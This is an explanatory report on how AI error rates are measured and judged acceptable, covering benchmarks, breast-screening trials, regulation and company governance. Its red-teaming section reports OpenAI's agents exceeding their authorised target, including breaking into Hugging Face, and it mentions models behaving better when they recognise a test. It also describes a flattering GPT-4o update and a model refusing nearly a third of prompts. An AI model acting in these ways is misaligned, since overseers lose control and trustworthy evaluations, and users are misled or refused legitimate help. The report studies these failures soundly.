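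The single-try score matters to someone with one question, but a company that runs a model thousands of times a day as part of a process has more reason to look at consistency. Neither figure measures the error rate in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. They also counted refusals as failures, since no prompt warranted one, and this lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by more than four points.

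The largest audit of news answers tested finished products instead of bare models. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised it with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists graded answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that they assessed 2,709 responses from the free versions and found some issue in 81% and a significant issue in 45%. The BBC/EBU toolkit for the project defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

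The error rate in this audit could be 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on what counts as an error. For example, a journalist would reject a true answer that credits the wrong newspaper, but a reader might find it good enough. The graders work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, which might have made them strict. They graded the answers in mid-2025, and the assistants now run on much newer models, so the figures are best read as a record of that year.

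### Which errors have fallen and which persist

Errors of factual recall have fallen quickly. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35% fewer on the memory test. But the error rate on the grounding test rose from about 26% to 31%, and the image score hardly changed. Google DeepMind highlighted the two reductions in its announcement and reported the increase only in the table of results.

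Models have also become much more willing to abstain. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of about 4% on the current version of the test. Artificial Analysis has revised the test since 2025, so the comparison is rough, but the revisions are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

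A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably leaves most of the questions unanswered, has the next lowest rate, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

Developers also report falling error rates. OpenAI's reported hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026). Because a company chooses the prompts for its own test, such a figure is better evidence of whether errors are becoming less frequent than of how often users will encounter them.

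Models have also improved in medicine. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on conversations about stroke care in October 2025 and June 2026. In October, GPT-5 produced two hallucinations and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced three, and each made one critical mistake. In June, GPT-5.5 made no counted errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a single hallucination. Some other models tested in June, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, still made a critical mistake.

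Invented software packages have been more persistent. Programmers install ready-made packages by name, so if a model keeps recommending one that does not exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 responses from each of five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned were invented. The best model in a 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. This comparison may understate progress among the strongest models, because GPT-4 Turbo was a leading model in its day, while the newer group includes small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini and none of the strongest models of 2026.

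The same research shows how much an error rate depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini invented packages at the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest rate per response. It refused nearly a third of the prompts, and a refusal contains no invented packages.

Until recently, errors with images were hard to reduce. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers in their test to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Letting a model reason for longer hardly reduces these errors. When they raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Better models make fewer of these errors. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 74% on the vision tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% less than three months later.

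Long professional tasks remain difficult for AI agents. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests whether agents can investigate a client's records and prepare reliable tax work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, where a pass required 95% of the marks. The low pass rate is due partly to the high pass mark and partly to the length of the work. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake.

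### Comparison with people

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends partly on who or what would otherwise do the job. The prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* are easy, but single human raters without calculators or other aids answered only 90.8% of the original ones correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row, but a person with 90.8% accuracy would have about a one in five chance if their mistakes were independent.

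People and models tend to make mistakes on different tasks. The human raters did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. They found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which were among the tasks models did worst on. A person and a model can therefore catch many of each other's mistakes. Two models are less useful for checking each other. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although they rarely failed on the other three.

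The best evidence on combining people with AI comes from breast screening. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed more than 250,000 Danish mammograms and found that the first radiologist to read a scan detected 63.7% of cancers. Two radiologists, with arbitration when they disagreed, detected 73.9%.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,915 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI system sorted the scans by risk, and about 90% went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared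 with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, which means about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer were called back unnecessarily. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

The AI-supported system still missed about a fifth of cancers, but the alternative was worse and would have stayed in use under a rule against releasing any system with known errors.

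The size of the benefit is less certain than the detection figures suggest. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Together with the detection shares, this implies that screening missed about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.8 without it that came to light before the next round. So AI helped to find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

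Results from routine practice are similar. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The study did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

These results do not justify conclusions about chatbots. A mammography system does one narrow task, a radiologist reviews the scan, and the alternative to using the system is well known. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sore calf might otherwise have seen a doctor, searched the web or done nothing, and how much the chatbot's errors matter depends on which of these it replaced.

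### What a clean test can prove

Several models in the Japanese stroke test made no counted errors. This result puts an upper limit on their error rate but cannot show that the rate is zero.

If a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. A system with that failure rate would fail about 100,000 times in 100 million uses. The true rate might be far lower, but these trials can't show whether it is.

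To show that a system fails at most ten times in 100 million uses, a developer would need 30 million trials without a failure. If an expert took five minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 years of full-time work.

AI judges are much cheaper, but they miss some failures. If a judge catches a share $s$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$. The FACTS image judge caught about 78% of contradictions. If a judge caught that share of failures, 3,000 apparently clean answers would support a bound of only about 1 in 780. This assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If it never detects a particular kind of failure, more testing with the same judge will not reveal it.

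The bound also requires the trials to be independent, and repeated runs of the same prompt often are not. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra usually got a given prompt right every time or wrong every time. For a model like that, running 300 prompts ten times each provides about as much evidence as 300 independent trials. The developer could truthfully report 3,000 runs without an error, but the bound would be 1 in 100.

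The test must also resemble actual use, which changes. A chatbot might fail on 1 in 10,000 questions in English and 1 in 100 in Swahili. While all its users write in English, a test in English will measure its failure rate accurately. If a fifth of the questions later come in Swahili, the overall failure rate will rise to about 1 in 480, roughly 20 times the rate measured in the test, without any change to the model.

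### Red teaming

The assumption fails completely when someone attacks the system deliberately. Ordinary users might type a particular strange sentence once in a billion requests, so a random test would almost certainly miss a failure that depends on it. An attacker who finds the sentence once can use it repeatedly or publish it. During an attack, the difficulty of finding an input that causes a failure matters more than the share of possible inputs that do.

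Red teaming addresses this by searching for failures instead of sampling, and one successful attempt is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Google's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, and the company describes the aim as uncovering risks "that standard evaluations might miss".

Red teaming cannot measure how common failures are, because testers choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble. If 30 of 100 attacks succeed, that does not mean 30% of users will meet a failure. An exercise that finds nothing shows only that those testers found nothing with the time and skills they had. Results are more informative when testers also record how long each success took. If a team needed an hour to break one version of a model and three weeks to break the next, the developer has probably made attacks harder.

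Developers can also turn a known failure into a repeatable test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

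This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the behaviour in situations like the ones in the test, but much weaker evidence about other situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advises reading the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will be too favourable however many trials the developer runs.

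### Incident records

Incident records cover real use, including situations that no tester thought of. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, began in 2020 and relies mainly on news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents. Companies also keep private records, such as the outside reports that Microsoft's security response centre investigates.

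An error reaches a public database only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public. Some errors are more likely than others to pass each step. Invented citations in court filings are unusually easy to discover, since opposing lawyers look them up and judges write about what they find. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points to invented material in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. An invented citation in an internal memo would probably go unrecorded. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the error is even less likely to be recorded, because the applicant sees only the rejection. A database with many legal cases and few hiring cases is therefore poor evidence about which field has more errors.

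Incident counts are equally unreliable as a measure of progress, because they don't account for how much people use AI. If people use AI ten times as much and its error rate halves, the number of incidents will rise fivefold even though each use has become safer. More press interest would raise the count further.

A single well-documented case can still show that a failure can happen in practice, and a second case after a repair shows that the repair was incomplete. Records can also expose failures in how people and AI work together. A 2024 study cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* found hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 on questions about federal court cases. Those rates are for the models alone. The court filings show that lawyers with money, training and a professional duty to check sometimes let fabrications through, a failure that no test of a model alone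 could have found.

Breast screening records are much better than either kind of database. Screening programmes record how many women they examine, and their staff can learn of missed cancers when these appear later. The developer of a health chatbot knows how many conversations took place, but seldom learns what happened to the people who followed the chatbot's advice.

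## How laws, standards and companies decide which errors are acceptable

Developers have to decide whether to release a system before they can know how many people its mistakes will harm. Several laws and standards govern that decision, but they mostly regulate how a company makes it and leave the company to choose how much error to accept.

### Who judges under the official rules

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of these rules. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Under Article 9, as published on the European Commission's website, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep reviewing them throughout the system's life. The provider must reduce these risks through design "in as far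 as technically feasible", add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and inform the organisations that use the system. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable".

Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), assigns that judgment to the provider. The provider must first set objective criteria, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". CEN-CENELEC, which unites Europe's standards bodies, sent the draft out for comment in May 2026, so the wording may change.

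In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) pointed out that providers would by default certify their own compliance, so a company could write the criteria, apply them and approve the result. They thought this inadequate for a judgement that depends so much on values, and wanted regulators and the people affected to have a say in it.

The Act treats accuracy similarly. Under the European Commission's *Article 15* text, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The provider must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. This helps buyers, but a single figure can mislead. For example, the filter that wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable messages is still wrong in most of its flags. Article 9 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic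 thresholds", so a provider cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

Companies don't have to comply with either article yet. The EU set dates in August 2026 and August 2027, then postponed both. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

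The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes the main American framework. It is voluntary and "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) advises organisations to follow their industry's rules where these exist and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because it draws staff and money away from the worst problems. If a system is already doing severe harm or could cause a catastrophe, however, NIST says the organisation should safely stop developing and using it until the risk is under control.

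NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) makes an organisation's executives responsible for these decisions. Staff should document the risk tolerance and the residual risk, show that the residual risk is within the tolerance, and decide whether to go ahead. This gives outsiders something to check, but a company that sets a high tolerance will easily meet it. NIST is now revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them does not affect the framework's approach to risk tolerance.

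ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text. The company must keep criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", and must consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It must then get "the designated management" to approve "acceptance of the residual AI risks". A certificate therefore shows that a manager accepted the remaining risk through a proper process, not that the risk is small.

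Regulators can set numerical limits on failure rates for mature technologies. Under guidance on certifying airliners, for example, a catastrophic system failure is acceptable only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. An airliner has a narrow purpose, and investigators study almost every crash. Neither is true of a chatbot, so a common limit for all AI systems is hard to imagine, though a limit for a single use, such as breast screening, seems feasible.

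### Methods for setting a limit

Most methods start from the definition of risk that NIST and CEN-CENELEC share, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The simplest version multiplies the two.

A health chatbot might have a million conversations a month, needlessly telling someone to see a doctor in 20,000 of them and telling someone with a blood clot to rest at home in 10. If the developer counts a needless referral as 1 unit of harm and a missed clot as 10,000, the missed clots account for 100,000 units a month and the needless referrals for 20,000, even though needless referrals are 2,000 times as common. Halving the number of missed clots would then prevent more harm than eliminating every needless referral.

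Suppose the developer makes the chatbot more cautious about leg pain. It then misses eight fewer clots but sends another 30,000 people to the doctor unnecessarily.

| Per million conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Needless referrals | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Missed clots | 10 | 2 |
| Total errors | 20,010 | 50,002 |
| Total harm in units | 120,000 | 70,000 |

The chatbot now makes two and a half times as many errors but does about 40% less harm, so a team that reported only the error rate would seem to have made the product worse.

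The result depends on the weight of 10,000, which is a moral judgement. The change is worthwhile only if a missed clot is at least 3,750 times as bad as a needless appointment. Most people would probably agree that it is, but a health service with a long waiting list might also want to count the patients delayed by the extra 30,000 appointments. Missed clots are also harder to measure than needless appointments because they are rarer. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot misses clots in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, the developer would need about 300,000 representative trials without a miss.

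Some harms cannot be calculated. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical limit for bias or intrusion on privacy. Companies, standards bodies and regulators will have to work out what is acceptable, partly from the case law on fundamental rights.

Developers can rank risks by multiplying severity by likelihood, but they need another rule to decide when to stop reducing them. One such rule comes from British workplace-safety law, which requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the usual version, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and others are too small to need attention. A company may run a risk between these extremes only if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

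ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose a system's remaining errors do £1 million of harm a year, and a safeguard costing £2 million a year would prevent nearly all of them. The safeguard would fail a cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company would probably still have to adopt it, because a cost of twice the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate.

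Teichmann reads the AI Act as a version of ALARP, the principle that risks should be kept "as low as reasonably practicable". In this reading, the banned uses are the intolerable risks, high-risk systems fall in the middle, and ordinary software such as spam filters needs little regulation. The comparison is helpful, but the Act sorts systems by their use, not by how often they fail. A CV-sorting tool must meet the high-risk rules even if it makes far fewer errors than a spam filter, which does not have to meet them.

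It is also unclear whether Article 9 allows providers to consider cost. The Commission's first draft required them to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the Commission had earlier rejected reading the same phrase in the medical device rules as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that such a standard is less strict than it looks. A developer can always run one more test, so every company has to stop somewhere. If the law forbids companies to mention cost, they will stop without giving their real reasons. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and an explicit weighing of costs against benefits.

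The final text is a compromise. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, but the test for those risks is technical feasibility, and the article does not mention money. Teichmann's reading is plausible, but a stricter court could reject it.

Software operations teams use another method, the error budget, which Google's engineers popularised in a 2016 book on site reliability. They argued that 100% is the wrong target for almost any service, because users can't notice the last fraction of a percent when their own phones and wireless connections fail more often. A team agrees on a target, such as 99.9% availability, and treats the remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, as its budget. Developers can release new features until the budget is used up, after which they stop releasing and work on reliability.

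An error budget lets engineers who want to release quickly and engineers who want stability agree on a rule before a dispute arises. A chatbot team could set one for wrong answers. A target of 99.9% would allow wrong answers in 1,000 of every million conversations. But a team notices an outage immediately and may never learn of a wrong answer, so it would have to estimate the number of errors from a sample. The developer would also need a separate and far smaller budget for severe errors, because a budget that treated all errors alike would allow all 1,000 to be missed blood clots.

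A release threshold is a limit that a model must meet before anyone outside the company can use it. For the most capable models, developers have set thresholds for dangerous abilities, which a model can show by giving correct answers, as well as for mistakes. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons until its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a comparable model without similar safeguards, even though the rival's release would not make OpenAI's own model less dangerous to the public.

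A developer's advice on limiting errors may never reach the customer. Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, reports a possible match when its confidence exceeds a threshold that the customer can change. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared members of Congress with a database of mugshots at the default setting, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%. But *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that Amazon had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85% and left the advice to raise them in manuals that customers did not read. At least one police client said it had not known that it needed to change the setting, so for customers like this one, Amazon's default determined how much error was acceptable.

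### Designing for the errors that remain

A developer can also make each remaining error less harmful. Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) covers this in a guidebook for designers. PAIR's *Be accountable for errors* advises teams to assume from the start that their system will make bad predictions, and to work out how a false positive and a false negative would each harm the user.

Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure* separates the stakes of a situation from the chance that an error will get past the user. The stakes are high in decisions about health, safety or money. The chance rises when the system has low confidence, or when the user is a novice, in a hurry or multitasking. Wrong music recommendations do little harm even if they happen every day, but a wrong drug dose is most dangerous when a tired carer with no medical training reads it.

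When a system cannot answer reliably, Google PAIR recommends that it explain why and offer another way forward. For example, a travel app that cannot predict next year's fares to Paris could suggest checking again in a month. The alternative also has to be safe. Its guidebook compares the designer with a waiter offering a substitute for an item that has run out. Offering Pepsi instead of Coke is harmless, but the waiter should think twice if the closest substitute contains a common allergen.

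Asking a person to confirm or take over can stop an error before it does harm, but only if the person is paying attention and understands the situation. Google PAIR gives the example of a navigation app that stops giving directions to a driver in rush-hour traffic on unfamiliar roads. Raji and colleagues cite fatal crashes of Uber and Tesla cars that a human was supposed to be supervising. American investigators partly blamed the lack of safeguards such as an alert when the driver's hands left the wheel. A company that relies on human confirmation therefore has to design for human errors too.

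Sometimes the safest choice is to remove a feature. Nest Labs made a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could silence by waving. In testing, the company found that other movements could turn the alarm off by accident. No sensor recognises waves perfectly, and Raji and colleagues argue that the detector was dangerous because it had no failsafe for this predictable mistake. Nest recalled it in 2014 and disabled the gesture with a software update.

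Appeals can correct an error only after it has affected someone, and only if the reviewer can overrule the system. When Idaho used a formula to set limits on disability assistance, the officials who heard appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. Appeals also put the burden of challenging an error on the person it harmed. In Britain, the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to take their English exam. The company classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas. Expert estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won, but only some of them won by disproving the accusation of cheating.

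Correcting an error includes fixing its cause as well as the individual result. Google PAIR suggests collecting feedback alongside apparently good results as well as error messages, and running separate quality checks for "background errors", which neither the user nor the system notices. It also warns that explanations can help attackers. If an email service explained why each spam message got through, spammers would learn how to avoid the filter.

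The two guidebook pages offer customer support but do not discuss compensation, which people usually have to seek through the law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Larger claims have been harder to win. A buyer who sues under a warranty can generally recover only about what the product cost, and Raji and colleagues reported in 2022 that no American products-liability verdict had ever been based on defective software. A revised directive on product liability will make European law more favourable to claimants by expressly covering software in products sold after 9 December 2026.

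### "No system is perfect"

Critics of this approach worry that it gives companies an excuse to release products they have barely tested. If every system makes mistakes, a company can call any particular mistake unavoidable.

Raji and colleagues discuss an argument by the legal scholar Bryan Choi that nobody can guarantee complex software is free of bugs. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent must ask how much testing would have been reasonable. Since no amount would have removed every bug, the court has no obvious place to draw the line. Choi does not conclude that developers should escape liability. He points out that car crashes are inevitable too, and that courts responded by asking whether a car's design had made the injuries worse.

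Raji and colleagues accept that no model can handle every unusual case, but they argue that the failures they studied were much more basic. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, and a state review later found that about 93% of the automated fraud findings it examined were wrong. The team behind Idaho's formula threw out two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. New York's transit authority went ahead with face recognition after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%. Proofs that some errors are unavoidable do not help defend any of these decisions.

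A proof that an AI system's error rate must be above zero does not establish whether 0.1%, 3% or 30% is acceptable. Suppose the lowest error rate an AI system can achieve on a task is 3%, but the people affected could reasonably be asked to bear only 1%. The company should then leave the task to someone or something else, because the system's error rate cannot be brought below 3%. If the company instead releases a system that errs 10% of the time, at most 3 of those 10 percentage points are unavoidable.

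Raji and colleagues go further and argue that a product that does not work should not be on sale, so there is no need to weigh its costs and benefits. This is convincing for MiDAS but harder to apply to a product that works for most people most of the time. They drew their examples from 283 reported failures between 2012 and 2021, which show how AI systems fail but not what share of them fail. Many of the systems were also simpler than today's language models.

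Their most useful category may be tasks that no system can perform, because the available data have no sound connection with what the system is supposed to detect. They give the example of inferring criminality from a person's face, and cite similar criticism of systems that claim to detect emotions. A person may scowl because of anger, concentration or bright sunlight. If nobody can say what the correct label would be, the system's error rate means very little, and collecting more data will not help.

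### Decisions to withdraw a system or not to sell it

Microsoft gave much the same reasons in June 2022 when it announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotions. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. The service would also stop guessing age, gender and several other attributes. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind and low-vision people.

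Microsoft's decision to stop offering emotion recognition has held up reasonably well. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so European law now forbids part of what Microsoft gave up voluntarily. But the capability is still on the market, because Amazon continued to offer emotion labels for faces after Microsoft had stopped, and general-purpose models can now describe the expression in a photograph.

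Commitments about face recognition have been less stable. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. But in 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British government for a biometric system that would include face matching. IBM maintained that this was not general-purpose face recognition, so its pledge was narrower than many people had assumed.

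Companies also turn down individual customers. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had rejected a financial firm's proposal to use AI in lending decisions because the system might perpetuate racial and gender bias. Companies usually don't announce such refusals, so outsiders can't tell how common they are or how many similar projects went ahead.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that had made the chatbot excessively flattering and sometimes led it to endorse users' doubts, anger or reckless plans. The company began to reverse the update three days after completing its release. In its account, OpenAI wrote that the automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the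 update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said that in future, concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the measurements looked good.

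## What company documents show about how the teams are organised

When testers have a doubt about a model, as OpenAI's did about GPT-4o, whether that doubt delays the launch depends on who hears it, what power that person has and who can overrule them. Companies describe parts of how this works in annual reports, safety frameworks and answers to questionnaires from international bodies.

### The main structures

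Large companies organise responsible AI in five main ways and usually combine several. Microsoft uses all five, so it can serve as the example for each.

At Microsoft, a central office writes the rules and runs the reviews. According to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the Office of Responsible AI decides which new policies are needed, leads the drafting with researchers, engineers and lawyers, and advises product teams on the law. Microsoft's chart of the programme puts the office below the board and the executive leadership. The office can delay a launch by setting requirements the product team must meet first, but the executives above it can presumably overrule it.

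A research group studies how systems fail and how to test them. Microsoft's examples are Aether, its long-standing advisory committee, and several groups in Microsoft Research. Researchers usually report to research managers rather than to the head of a product, so they have less reason to play down a fault. But Microsoft does not describe them as having a vote on releases, and they affect launches mainly when other staff adopt their methods. In 2026, for example, Microsoft released ASSERT, a tool, based on its researchers' work, that turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests.

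An embedded practitioner normally reports to the managers of her product team. She hears about design decisions while they are still easy to change. But to delay a launch, she has to persuade a manager who wants to release the product and who may also decide on her promotion. If she fails, she needs to be able to raise her concern with someone else. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) provides for an anonymous reporting channel and protection from retaliation.

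A hub structure connects the central office with contacts in each division. Since 2020 Microsoft's product groups have had responsible-AI champions, who prepare colleagues for reviews and pass on new rules. Each division also has a lead who runs the process and a corporate vice-president who answers for the division's compliance. These people work for their divisions, not for the Office of Responsible AI. A champion has no stated veto and can do little more than advise colleagues and alert the office, while the vice-president presumably has the seniority to stop a launch in the division. The arrangement makes someone clearly accountable, but it can make one executive answerable for both a product's safety and its launch date.

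Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, a committee of vice-presidents, supervises the whole programme. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice-president of AI, lead the council. Microsoft's responsible-AI leaders also report regularly to the board's committee on environmental, social and public policy. The council's members are senior enough to stop almost any product. But the council meets quarterly, and about 600 generative-AI products and features go through review between meetings, so it cannot examine each one.

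### Google's seven layers

In its February 2026 progress report, Google divides its governance of AI into seven layers:

- **Research:** Researchers look for current and emerging risks, including those of robots and of agents that act for a user.
- **Policies and frameworks:** Staff and outside experts write rules about what models may produce, on subjects such as child safety and medical information. Separate frameworks cover security and frontier risk.
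- **Testing:** Automated evaluations and red teams check systems against these rules.
- **Mitigation:** Developers train models to follow the rules and add filters outside the model. They also release products gradually across languages and regions, with extra protection for users under 18.
- **Launch review and reporting:** Experts judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and Google publishes documents about a model's creation and intended use.
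- **Monitoring and enforcement:** Automated systems and human reviewers look for faults and misuse after launch.
- **Governance forums:** Committees approve releases and advise senior management.

Google reviews models separately from the applications built on them. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of new models. Applications go through the company's launch software and a central review by risk experts, and particular kinds of application also go to additional forums.

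Separate reviews make sense because a model's risks depend on the product it is used in. A model that summarises web pages can mislead a reader, but the same model inside Google's Chrome browser can also spend money. For its Chrome agent, Google therefore added a second AI model that blocks actions the user did not intend, and the company requires a person to confirm purchases, social-media posts and the use of passwords. Reviewers who looked only at the model might not have considered purchases.

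The Launch Review forum appears to have real power, since it approves releases and can therefore withhold approval. However, it belongs to Google DeepMind, which also builds the models. Google does not say who the forum's members are, whether one objection is enough to stop a release, or who could reverse its decision. Without those details, an outsider cannot judge how independent the forum is.

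A year earlier, in its answers to a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7 countries, Google (2025) named a different body, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council. The council reviewed early ethics and safety assessments of new capabilities and advised developers while they were still working on the model. It later looked at test results, and its decisions would "inform releases", which is a weaker power than approving them. Google has not explained how the forum and the council are related, so the new wording may reflect a new structure or only a new description.

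The AGI Futures Council is more senior than the forum but has no stated power over individual launches. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The council's members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, its parent company, and they advise both groups on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Directors both give and receive this advice, so the board will probably read it. Besides risk, the council's agenda includes scientific "moonshots" and spreading the benefits of AI.

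Google's testing teams provide evidence to the people who make decisions. The content red team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. A separate AI Red Team imitates attackers who try to break into AI systems. Google has also formed a Novel AI Testing team for products such as advanced agents and assistants that draw on a user's personal data. Testing an agent on the live internet could harm other people, so Google built a closed imitation of the internet where agents can make mistakes safely.

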